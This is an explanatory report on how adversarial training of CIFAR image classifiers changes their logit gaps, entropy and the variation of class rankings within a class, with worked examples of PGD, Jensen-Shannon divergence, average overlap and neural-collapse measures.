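# How adversarial training changes the variety of a classifier's outputs for inputs of the same class

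## What a classifier outputs and how adversarial training changes its training

An image classifier takes a picture and gives a probability to each class on a fixed list. Adversarial training makes such a classifier, usually a neural network, harder to fool with adversarial attacks. These are small changes to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, that an attacker chooses so that the network gets the class wrong. The method works up to a point, but it also changes the probabilities that the network gives for unaltered pictures. For pictures of frogs, a network will mostly rank "frog" first, followed by other classes, perhaps cat, bird or deer. This report is about whether those other classes vary more from one frog picture to the next after adversarial training than after standard training, which uses only unaltered pictures.

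Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, reported that they do, at least in the fairly small networks they trained. They used images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets common in this research. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes CIFAR-10 as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Researchers train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000, which include 1,000 per class. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images and 100 test images. Its classes are grouped into 20 superclasses, such as aquatic mammals, which contains beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale.

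A standard CIFAR-10 label gives only one class. It does not record whether a particular frog looks a little like a cat, so it cannot be used to check which classes a classifier ranks second or third.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total:

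$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ its probability.

A network with three classes might give a picture of a frog logits of 4 for frog, 2 for cat and 1 for truck. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The probability of the top class, 0.844, is the network's confidence. The logit gap, the largest logit minus the second largest, is 2. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would not change them, and a gap of 2 always makes the top class about 7.4 times as likely as the second. Softmax also preserves order, so the logits and the probabilities rank the classes the same way.

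Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. For the frog above, the loss is −ln 0.844, or 0.17. If the picture had been a cat, the same output would have given a loss of −ln 0.114, or 2.17. In the university lecture *Softmax, Regularization, Gradient Descent*, Wehrwein treats the logits as unnormalised log probabilities, so the loss can also be computed by subtracting the true class's logit from the logarithm of the total (4.17 − 4 = 0.17). Standard training computes this loss on a batch of pictures, works out how it would change with each weight in the network, moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats with the next batch.

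The loss depends only on the true class's probability. With frog at 0.844, the remaining 0.156 could all go to cat, or all to truck, and the loss would still be 0.17. So for any single picture, cross-entropy determines how much probability the label should get, but not how the other classes should rank. Their order comes from the features the network learned across the whole training set.

### The min-max problem

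Standard training minimises the loss on pictures as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in a form that later work has largely kept, in which the network minimises the worst loss that an attacker can cause near each picture:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

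$\theta$ is the network's weights, $x$ a picture, $y$ its label, $\delta$ a perturbation, $S$ the set of allowed perturbations and $L$ the loss. The inner maximization is an attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is training, which changes the weights so that the loss is low even under that perturbation. The label stays the same because a slightly altered picture of a frog still shows a frog.

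Suppose an attack on the three-class network shifts the logits from 4, 2 and 1 to 2.5, 3 and 1. The probabilities become 0.348, 0.574 and 0.078, so the network now predicts "cat", and the loss rises from 0.17 to 1.06. Standard training would change the weights only slightly for this picture because it uses the original loss of 0.17, whereas adversarial training updates them using the loss of 1.06.

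Under the usual rule for $S$, each colour value may change by at most 8/255 of its range, which is eight levels up or down on the scale from 0 to 255. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 such values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and the attacker may change all of them at once.

Finding the true maximum over that region is out of reach for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The name is slightly confusing, because the procedure climbs the loss instead of descending it. For one picture it runs as follows:

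1. Add a random perturbation within the limit, so that the search does not always begin at the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values. This gives, for each of the 3,072 values, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss.
3. Discard the sizes of these gradients, keep their signs, and move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
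4. Project: if a value now lies more than 8/255 from the original, put it back at the limit.
5. Repeat from the second step until ten steps are done, then use the resulting picture, with its original label, for an ordinary update of the weights.

In symbols, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

with $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi_{S(x)}$ the projection back into the permitted region around the original picture $x$. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, used these settings, a limit of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255, as did Seguin and colleagues two years earlier. Mądry and colleagues had used seven steps of the same size. Ten steps cover up to 20 levels, more than the 16 between the two edges of the permitted range, so a value can reach either edge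 from any starting point.

PGD's many steps matter in training. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of the full permitted size, and Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on such one-step attacks at the larger limits overfitted to them and showed no resistance to PGD. They also tested whether PGD was missing much stronger perturbations. For a handful of test pictures, they restarted it from 100,000 random points each, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not find much worse perturbations, but acknowledged that this experimental evidence does not rule out a rare one with a far higher loss.

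Adversarial training takes more computing time because every weight update needs ten extra gradient computations. On the same hardware, a standard training run took Seguin and colleagues 1.66 hours and an adversarial one took 18 hours.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that applies cross-entropy to the clean picture and adds a penalty for the difference between the network's outputs on the clean picture and on an attacked version of it. The penalty's weight controls the trade-off between accuracy on clean pictures and resistance to attack.

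### Clean and adversarial accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures for which the network ranks the true class first. Adversarial accuracy, which many papers call robust accuracy, is the share that the network still classifies correctly after an attack alters each picture within the permitted limit.

Adversarial accuracy means little without the name of the attack. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, but its adversarial accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Weak attacks make a network look more robust than it is, and the field has since converged on AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. Seguin and colleagues ran the first two, using the second only on pictures that the network still classified correctly after the first. They confirmed on a few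 networks that the full suite gave similar results.

Zhang and colleagues divide a network's errors under attack into pictures it gets wrong even without an attack and pictures it gets right but that lie close enough to a boundary between classes for a permitted perturbation to move them across. Seguin and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-18 (a convolutional network with 18 layers) on CIFAR-10. It reached 94.5% clean accuracy and 0.00% adversarial accuracy, so the attack succeeded on every picture the network had classified correctly, and those pictures account for nearly all its errors under attack. After adversarial training, the same design reached 74.0% and 41.5%, so it got 26.0% of the pictures wrong without any attack and another 32.5% because of the attack. On CIFAR-100, the standard network scored 76.1% and zero, and the adversarially trained one scored 49.1% and 19.3%.

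That loss of clean accuracy is typical, though its size may not be. When Zhang and colleagues raised the TRADES penalty weight from 0.1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 26.5% to 50.6% while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. This difference in accuracy complicates any comparison of outputs between standard and adversarially trained networks, because a network that makes more mistakes on images of frogs will, for that reason alone, rank a wider variety of classes first.

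The network that Seguin and colleagues studied was also not strong for its kind. They used the version from the fortieth of 200 passes through the training data because it suited a later experiment, in which a second network learned from its outputs. Wu and colleagues used the same architecture and PGD settings and reached 82.5% accuracy on clean inputs and 48.8% on adversarial ones. With TRADES, they reached about 83% and 50%.

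### Where CIFAR-10 stands now

The best networks are now well above these figures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 98 CIFAR-10 models that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists for the 8/255 limit. They average 87.49% clean and 53.44% adversarial accuracy, and the most robust of them reaches 93.6% and 75.28%. That model is a very large convolutional network with an extra step after training, which *MeanSparse* (2024) describes. Most of the robustness was there before this step, which raised the network's accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack from 76.36% to 78.21%.

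A different design, the vision transformer, has reached almost the same level. It is built on the attention mechanism that language models use. Wu, Song and colleagues reported 95.76% clean and 74.97% adversarial accuracy for one in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper. They trained it with TRADES on a mixture of real pictures and synthetic ones from an image generator. Synthetic pictures raised a smaller transformer's accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack from 56.9%, when it was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, to 73.8%, when nine tenths of its training data was synthetic.

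Small networks have gained far less. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with a new fast method, close to what TRADES achieved on that architecture years earlier. The gap between 50% and 75% therefore depends more on network size and training data than on how recent the method is.

Perfect accuracy on attacked pictures is not a sensible target, since some of them are hard for people too. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures at about 90%. The estimate comes from a very small group of people, who looked only at the 2,629 pictures that the strongest network in the study had misclassified under attack. It assumes that people would classify all the other pictures correctly, so it is probably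 too high.

For the question about frogs, the measurements by Seguin and colleagues come from a small network with 41.5% adversarial accuracy, trained without synthetic data. Networks with 75% adversarial accuracy may rank the alternative classes differently.

### Two meanings of "varied"

The variety of a classifier's outputs can mean two things. Per-image spread is how widely the classifier distributes probability over the classes for a single image. Within-class variation is how much its predictions differ between images that share a true class.

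Predictions can be spread across classes for each image without varying between images of the same class, and the reverse is also possible. A network could give every frog picture the same prediction, with frog slightly more probable than cat and cat slightly more probable than deer. Each prediction would be spread out, but there would be no variation within the class. Another network could assign almost all the probability to frog every time, with most of the remainder going to cat for one picture, ship for the next and bird for a third. Each prediction would be concentrated, but the ranking of the classes would change from picture to picture.

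Adversarial training appears to affect both how concentrated single predictions are and how much predictions vary within a class. Seguin and colleagues found smaller logit gaps, which make single predictions less concentrated, and class rankings that agreed less between images of the same class. But the training objective acts directly only on concentration, because cross-entropy depends on the probability of the true class, which determines how much is left for the others. Neither the min-max problem nor TRADES contains a term that compares one frog picture with another; TRADES compares a picture only with an attacked copy of itself. If adversarial training makes the alternatives vary more between frog pictures, it does so as a side effect.

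## How to measure variation in outputs within a class

Per-image spread and within-class variation need separate measures. Suppose two classifiers, each with the classes cat, dog, frog and truck, process the same three pictures of cats. Classifier A gives cat a probability of 0.7 and dog 0.3 for every picture. Classifier B also gives cat 0.7 for every picture, but puts the other 0.3 on dog for the first, frog for the second and truck for the third. The per-image spread is the same for both classifiers, but only B's predictions vary within the class.

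### Entropy and the Jensen-Shannon divergence

The usual measure of per-image spread is entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. It is highest when all classes are equally likely, at ln *K* for *K* classes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Each of A's predictions has an entropy of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.611 nats. So does each of B's, because it makes no difference to the formula which class has the 0.3.

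The two classifiers get different entropies if we average their predictions before computing the entropy. A's average prediction over the three pictures is still 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, with an entropy of 0.611. B's average is 0.7 for cat and 0.1 for each of the other classes, with an entropy of 0.940. Subtracting the per-image entropy leaves zero for A and 0.330 for B, using unrounded entropies. This difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of within-class variation that is zero only when all the predictions are identical.

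The same split works for any number of pictures *n*:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p^{(i)}) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{(i)} \,\|\, \bar p)$$

Here $p^{(i)}$ is the prediction for picture $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average prediction. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \ln(p_c/q_c)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The identity follows from writing the log of the ratio as a difference of logs. Averaged over the pictures, the $\ln p^{(i)}$ part gives minus the mean per-image entropy, and the $\ln \bar p$ part gives the entropy of the average. For B, every picture contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1), or 0.330. Cat contributes nothing because its probability always equals its average.

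The entropy of a class's average prediction therefore mixes the two effects, and a rise in it could come from either.

Nielsen (2021), in *Jensen-Shannon divergence and diversity index*, traces the general formula for the Jensen-Shannon divergence to a 1991 paper by Lin. Sibson had reached the same quantity in 1969 by looking for the distribution with the smallest average Kullback-Leibler divergence from a set of distributions, which is the average of the set.

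The Jensen-Shannon divergence depends on the classifier's confidence, which is a drawback when comparing standard and adversarial training. Suppose a more confident version of B gives cat 0.97 on all three inputs and puts the remaining 0.03 on dog for the first, frog for the second and truck for the third. Its second choice changes as much as B's, but its divergence is only 0.03 × ln 3, or 0.033, a tenth of B's. Adversarial training lowers confidence, so it could raise the divergence even if the classifier's alternatives to cat varied no more than before.

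### Average overlap

Average overlap avoids this problem by using only the class rankings. For two rankings and a depth *i*, let *O*(*i*) be the fraction of the top *i* classes that the rankings share. The average overlap at *k* is the mean of these fractions down to depth *k*:

$$\mathrm{AO@}k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} O(i)$$

The rankings cat-dog-frog and cat-frog-dog agree on the top class, so *O*(1) is 1. Their top two have only cat in common, so *O*(2) is 0.5, and their top three contain the same classes, so *O*(3) is 1. The average, AO@3, is 2.5/3, or 0.83. Disagreement about first place lowers AO@3 more. The rankings cat-dog-frog and dog-cat-frog have overlaps of 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67. The top ranks affect AO@3 most because a class that both rankings put first counts as shared at every depth.

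A has an AO@2 of 1 between any two of the cat pictures. B has 0.75, because the two pictures always share a top class but never a second class. The more confident version of B also has 0.75.

A score needs a chance level for comparison. If two rankings of *K* classes are random, each class in the top *i* of one has a probability of *i*/*K* of being in the top *i* of the other. The expected value of *O*(*i*) is then *i*/*K*, and averaging over the depths gives

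$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{i}{K} = \frac{k+1}{2K}$$

With four classes and *k* = 3, chance gives 0.5, which makes the 0.83 above less impressive. On CIFAR-10, the chance level is 0.2 at *k* = 3 but 0.55 at *k* = 10, so scores at different values of *k* are not comparable.

Random rankings are also a weak baseline. Ekstrøm, Gerds and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential rank agreement methods for comparison of ranked lists*, use them as a reference but call the assumption of randomness quite unrealistic. It is especially unrealistic for images of one class, because accurate classifiers usually rank the true class first, so the rankings agree on first place. If two rankings of ten classes both put the true class first and order the other nine at random, the expected AO@3 is 0.68, compared with 0.2 for fully random rankings.

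Average overlap is sensitive to accuracy. If a network classifies 95% of frog pictures correctly, it will rank frog first for both of two randomly chosen frog pictures about 90% of the time. At 75% accuracy, that happens only about 56% of the time, which lowers the average overlap. One remedy is to use only correctly classified pictures and delete the true class from each ranking before comparing the rankings.

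The average overlap between ranked lists can depend heavily on the top ranks, as an example from genetics shows. Ekstrøm and colleagues compared two statistical methods that ranked 3,051 genes by how well each gene distinguished two kinds of leukaemia. Both methods put the same two genes first. When the researchers removed those two genes and repeated the analysis, the average overlap at each depth looked completely different. Their own measure, based on the standard deviation of each gene's rank across the lists, stayed roughly the same from the third rank down.

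The overlap can be extended to more than two lists by counting only the items that appear in all of them. This would not suit the 1,000 frog pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set, because a single picture with a different top class would bring *O*(1) to zero. Averaging the overlap over pairs of pictures works better.

Seguin and colleagues credit average overlap to *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* by Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), but that paper introduced a closely related measure, rank-biased overlap. Webber and his co-authors designed rank-biased overlap for lists such as search results, which may be incomplete or share only some items. Ekstrøm and colleagues also cite a 2003 paper by Fagin and others for average overlap.

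The two measures use the same fractions *O*(*i*). As *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025) explains, average overlap is their plain mean and rank-biased overlap is a weighted sum. In the version that *Finding Influential Bloggers* (2015) uses, the weight starts at 0.15 for the top rank and shrinks by 15% with each further rank. A classifier always ranks the same fixed list of classes, so the plain mean is enough. (Seguin and colleagues print *O*(*k*) inside the sum where *O*(*i*) belongs. Taken literally, their formula would average the same number *k* times.)

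### The shuffling test

Average overlap measures different things depending on which rankings are compared. Seguin and colleagues took pairs of networks trained in the same way from different random seeds and compared their rankings of the classes for the same picture. They then shuffled the pictures within each class, so that they compared one network's ranking for a frog picture with the other's ranking for a different frog picture. Because the networks and the class stay the same, any fall in overlap shows how much the rankings depend on the individual picture.

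Two networks that both behave like A would have an AO@2 of 1 before and after the shuffle. Two that both behave like B would also start at 1, because they agree on which cat picture resembles a dog and which resembles a truck. Their AO@2 would drop to 0.75 once the shuffle paired each picture with a different one.

The fall in overlap after shuffling captures only variation that the two networks share. If each network changed its second-ranked class from picture to picture in its own arbitrary way, their overlap on the same picture would already be low, and shuffling would hardly lower it further. The level of overlap after shuffling therefore matters too. A low level suggests that rankings vary within the class, and a large fall shows that the variation follows something in the pictures.

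Neither number measures only variation within the class. The overlap after shuffling is also lower if the two networks have different typical rankings for frogs, even when neither network's ranking varies from one frog to another. Comparing different pictures within a single network would rule that out. The fall in overlap can also come partly from shared mistakes. If two networks misclassify the same frog as a cat, they agree on that picture, but shuffling pairs it with a different frog and the agreement is lost. Mistakes could also account for some of the lower overlap that Seguin and colleagues found after shuffling for adversarially trained networks.

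### Variation in features

Researchers can also measure within-class variation in a network's features, the list of numbers that its last hidden layer computes from a picture. The final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of those features plus a constant, so two frog pictures with the same features must have the same logits, probabilities and class ranking.

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) examines how the features of training images change after standard networks have learned to classify nearly all of them correctly. As training continued, the features of each class moved closer to their mean. The paper calls this variability collapse, or NC1, and it is one of four related changes that make up neural collapse.

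To measure it, researchers compare two covariance matrices, which describe how much the features vary and in which directions. The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ describes how pictures vary around the mean of their own class. The between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$ describes how the class means vary around the overall mean. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, gives the usual formula:

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

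where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and † marks the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none.

With a single feature, NC1 is the variance within classes divided by the variance of the class means, then divided by the number of classes. Suppose three cat pictures have feature values of 4, 5 and 6, and three truck pictures have −4, −5 and −6. The variance within each class is 0.667 and the variance of the two class means is 25, so NC1 is 0.667/25 divided by 2, or 0.013. Doubling every value would multiply both variances by four and leave NC1 unchanged.

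The means of *K* classes differ along at most *K* − 1 directions, while a network may have hundreds of features. Because of the pseudoinverse, variation along any other direction adds nothing to NC1, however large it is.

A low NC1 does not guarantee that the rankings agree. Papyan and colleagues also found that the class means move towards equal distances from one another and that the final layer's weights line up with them. If both processes were complete, all the wrong classes would have the same logit. When they are nearly complete, small remaining differences between pictures determine which class comes second, so a standard network could have an NC1 close to zero and still rank the wrong classes differently for every frog. The rankings can also be identical when NC1 is high, if the features vary mainly in how far they put frog ahead of the other classes.

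### The effect of temperature

Dividing every logit by the same positive number, the temperature, before applying softmax changes how concentrated the predictions are. A temperature above 1 spreads the probabilities out. At a temperature of 2, B's probability for cat falls from 0.7 to 0.604, and its probability for the alternative rises from 0.3 to 0.396.

| Measure | A | B | B at temperature 2 |
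|---|---|---|---|
| Per-image entropy (nats) | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.671 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction (nats) | 0.611 | 0.940 | 1.106 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.330 | 0.435 |
| AO@2 between different pictures | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Changing the temperature changes entropy and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but it keeps the logits in the same order, so accuracy and average overlap stay the same. NC1 also stays the same, because it is computed from the features, which come before the logits.

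Seguin and colleagues found smaller logit gaps after adversarial training, which somewhat resembles the effect of a higher temperature. If adversarial training had only this effect, entropy would rise and the Jensen-Shannon divergence could rise too, but average overlap would not change. A drop in average overlap must therefore have another cause, whether more varied alternatives or more mistakes.

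### Differences in accuracy between classes

Some papers use similar terms for a different question, namely whether a network is better at some classes than at others. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, define "class-wise variance" as the variance of accuracy across classes:

$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}(a_c - \bar a)^2$$

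where $a_c$ is the accuracy on class $c$ and $\bar a$ the average over classes. On CIFAR-10 they report 10.75 for standard training and 284.43 for adversarial training, about 26 times as much. These correspond to standard deviations of roughly 3 and 17 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst class was 10.8 points for standard training and 52.8 for adversarial training.

However, the standard figures are for clean accuracy and the adversarial ones are for accuracy under attack, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with that of the attack. The variance depends heavily on the attack. For another adversarially trained network, Tian and colleagues measured 224.3 under PGD, but only 56.1 when the perturbations came from an attack on a different network.

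Differences in accuracy between classes don't necessarily reflect variation in outputs within a class. A network that gave every frog picture the ranking cat, dog, frog, truck would have zero accuracy on frogs but no variation within that class. Another network could classify 70% of every class correctly, so that its class-wise variance in accuracy was zero, and still rank the other classes differently for each picture.

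The same paper's "class-wise variance of confidence" measures per-image spread, although its name sounds closer to within-class variation. It is the variance of the probabilities within each prediction, averaged over the images in a class. A and B both score 0.0825.

The paper's counts of predicted labels come closer to measuring variation in outputs within a class. Without any attack, one adversarially trained network labelled 710 of the 1,000 cat pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set as cat, 88 as dog, 64 as frog and 43 as bird, with the other 95 spread over the six remaining classes. The counts include only the top-ranked class for each picture, so they don't show which class came second for the 710 cats that the network got right.

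## How widely a single prediction spreads its probability

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, found that adversarial training narrowed the gap between the true class's logit and the other logits on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, even though a wider gap might be expected to make attacks harder. The logits also shrank on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and they shrank more when the attacks used in training were stronger.

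A network can resist attacks despite small gaps if its logits change slowly as the picture changes. Shafahi and colleagues approximated each logit as a linear function of the colour values. The smallest change per colour value that lets class $j$ overtake the true class $y$ is then

$$\epsilon_j = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j \rVert_1}$$

The numerator is the gap between the two logits. The denominator is how fast an attacker can close that gap, which is the sum, over all the colour values, of the absolute differences between the two logits' gradients. Suppose a standard network has a gap of 10 and a denominator of 1,000, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of 0.01, or about 2.5 levels out of 255, is enough to change the prediction. An adversarially trained network with a gap of only 2 but a denominator of 50 would withstand changes of up to 0.04, or about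 10 levels, which is more than the usual limit of 8.

On MNIST, the denominator shrank far more than the gap. The formula also predicted that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network would classify 55.0% of pictures correctly under attack, close to the measured 56.2%. It was much less accurate on MNIST, where the permitted perturbations are larger, predicting 56.7% when the network reached 95.3%.

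Small gaps alone do not make a network robust. Label smoothing, which moves part of each training label's probability from the true class to the others, also shrinks the gaps. When Shafahi and colleagues used it alone on MNIST, robustness fell slightly, because the smaller gaps cancelled out the benefit of the smaller gradients.

They attribute the smaller logit gaps after adversarial training to the cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a two-class network has to use the same logit gap for every picture. Its loss is lowest when its confidence equals the share of pictures it gets right. At 95% accuracy, the best gap is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. If attacks during training lower its accuracy to 70%, the best gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.

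### How the gaps change during training

Seguin and colleagues tracked the largest logit and the logit gap in their ResNet-18 networks over 200 epochs (passes through the training data). In standard training on CIFAR-10, the largest logit soon rose for all the training images, giving a nearly symmetric distribution with a high mean. In adversarial training, it rose for only some of them, so most values stayed low, with a long tail of high ones.

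The logit gaps followed the same pattern. At epoch 40, the distribution of the adversarially trained network's gaps peaked at zero, and few gaps were larger than 5. A gap of 5 means the network assigns the top class about 148 times the probability of the second.

After epoch 100, when the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth, the adversarially trained network's gaps on training pictures came to resemble the standard network's, but its gaps on test pictures stayed small and skewed. Seguin and colleagues suggest a link with overfitting, which is common in adversarial training after such a cut. How the two kinds of training compare in confidence therefore depends on the epoch and on whether the pictures come from the training set.

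Adversarial training makes gaps smaller on average. Even so, among the pictures that an adversarially trained network classified, those with larger gaps were more likely to survive an attack, and those with gaps near zero were not robust. In the standard network, the attack succeeded on every picture, however large the gap. The formula above can account for both findings if the denominator differs much more between the two networks than between pictures in the same network.

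CIFAR-100 gave similar results, except that the standard network's gaps were smaller on average than on CIFAR-10, probably because the task is harder.

### Entropy on correct, misclassified and attacked pictures

Entropy takes every class into account, while the logit gap involves only the top two. Wu and colleagues compared the entropy of predictions from two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. The standard network's predictions had low entropy on images it classified correctly. On images it misclassified, their entropy ranged fairly evenly from low to high, so the network made many of its mistakes with confidence. The adversarially trained network's predictions tended to have high entropy when they were wrong.

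They also tested both networks on pictures from CIFAR-100, most of which show things outside the ten classes. The standard network's predictions still had low entropy, while the adversarially trained network's predictions had high entropy on average. Entropy does not measure whether the probabilities are accurate, which is a question of calibration.

Under a ten-step PGD attack, the standard network's entropy stayed low and the adversarially trained network's stayed high. Wu and colleagues then used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare each network's predictions for clean pictures with its predictions for the attacked versions. The standard network's predictions changed drastically, while the adversarially trained network's changed little, even when the attack succeeded. For example, an attack that changes a prediction from 0.99 frog and 0.01 cat to 0.01 frog and 0.99 cat gives a divergence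 of 0.637 nats. An attack that changes a prediction from 0.5 frog, 0.4 cat and 0.1 deer to 0.4 frog, 0.5 cat and 0.1 deer also changes the predicted class, but the divergence is only 0.006 nats.

*Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) likewise reports that networks' wrong predictions on attacked pictures often have low entropy, and that stronger attacks lower it further. This is probably because an attack that maximises the loss continues after the predicted class has changed. Entropy is high near the boundary, where two classes are almost equally likely, and falls as the attack raises the wrong class's probability further. In an adversarially trained network the logits change more slowly, so the attack reaches its perturbation limit before it gets far past the boundary.

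### A case with an exact solution

A simple invented example shows how training on attacked inputs can lower confidence. Suppose each input is a single number *x*. Inputs from class A follow a normal distribution with mean +1 and variance 1, inputs from class B follow one with mean −1 and variance 1, and the classes are equally common. The classifier gives class A the probability

$$p(A \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-wx}}$$

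where *w* is the one weight that training can change, and *wx* is A's logit minus B's.

At any *x*, the density of class A divided by that of class B is

$$\frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2}}{e^{-(x+1)^2/2}} = e^{2x}$$

so the correct difference between the logits is 2*x*, and standard training gives a weight of 2.

When the weight is positive, an attacker who can shift each input by up to 0.5 raises the loss most by moving inputs from A down by 0.5 and inputs from B up by 0.5. Adversarial training therefore fits the classifier to two distributions with means of +0.5 and −0.5. The ratio of their densities is $e^{x}$, so the best weight is 1. With means of ±*μ*, variance *σ*² and a shift of *ε* smaller than *μ*, the best weight is 2(*μ* − *ε*)/*σ*².

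In this example, adversarial training only halves the logits, which is the same as raising the temperature from 1 to 2. At the clean input *x* = 1, this lowers the probability of class A from 0.88 to 0.73 and raises the entropy from 0.37 to 0.58 nats. Both classifiers have their boundary at zero, so they always predict the same class and have the same clean accuracy (84%) and adversarial accuracy (69%). Adversarial training makes a real network more robust by also changing the features it learns, but this example has no features to learn.

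### A theorem for two classes

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general theorem for two classes. Under this theorem, an adversarially trained classifier's entropy on any clean input is at least as high as a standard classifier's.

The proof uses two lemmas. The first is a well-known result about cross-entropy. If the true probability of class A for an input is *z*, the loss in standard training with unlimited data is lowest when the classifier also outputs *z* for A.

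The second lemma covers adversarial training. Let *α* be the classifier's output for A on the clean input, and suppose an attack can lower the probability of the true class by *β*, whichever class that is. The label is A with probability *z*, so the average loss under attack is

$$-z\ln(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\ln(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *α* to zero gives

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

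which is the same as

$$\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\beta)\left(z-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The best output is therefore closer than the true probability to one half, where two-class entropy is highest. If *z* is 0.9 and *β* is 0.1, the output falls to 0.82 and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.47 nats. The argument only makes sense when *β* is below one half, because the attacked probability of A at this optimum is *z*(1 − 2*β*), but the paper states the theorem for any *β* of zero or more.

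The proof also assumes that *β* is fixed, but in practice it depends on the network. If training could make the output constant across all permitted changes to a picture, *β* would be zero there and the theorem would imply no rise in entropy. Something like this may happen to training pictures late in training, when Seguin and colleagues found that their logit gaps were large even with adversarial training.

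The lemma also simplifies by treating each input separately, although attacked versions of different inputs can overlap. The example with normal distributions has an exact answer for comparison. At *x* = 1, an attack can lower the adversarially trained classifier's probability for A by 0.109. With that value of *β*, the lemma gives an output of 0.80, but the exact answer is 0.73. So the lemma gives the correct direction of change but underestimates its size.

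With more than two classes, lower confidence does not always mean higher entropy. A prediction of 0.7 for one class and 0.1 for each of three others has an entropy of 0.94 nats. A prediction of 0.6 for one class and 0.4 for another is less confident but has an entropy of only 0.67 nats. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium. They offer it as a guide for research rather than a final theory.

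### Entropy in networks from RobustBench

Ledda and colleagues also measured entropy in 15 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and in eight networks trained on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 8,000 test pictures from each dataset. Entropy varied widely among these robust networks, but these measurements included no standard networks, so they cannot show whether adversarial training raised entropy.

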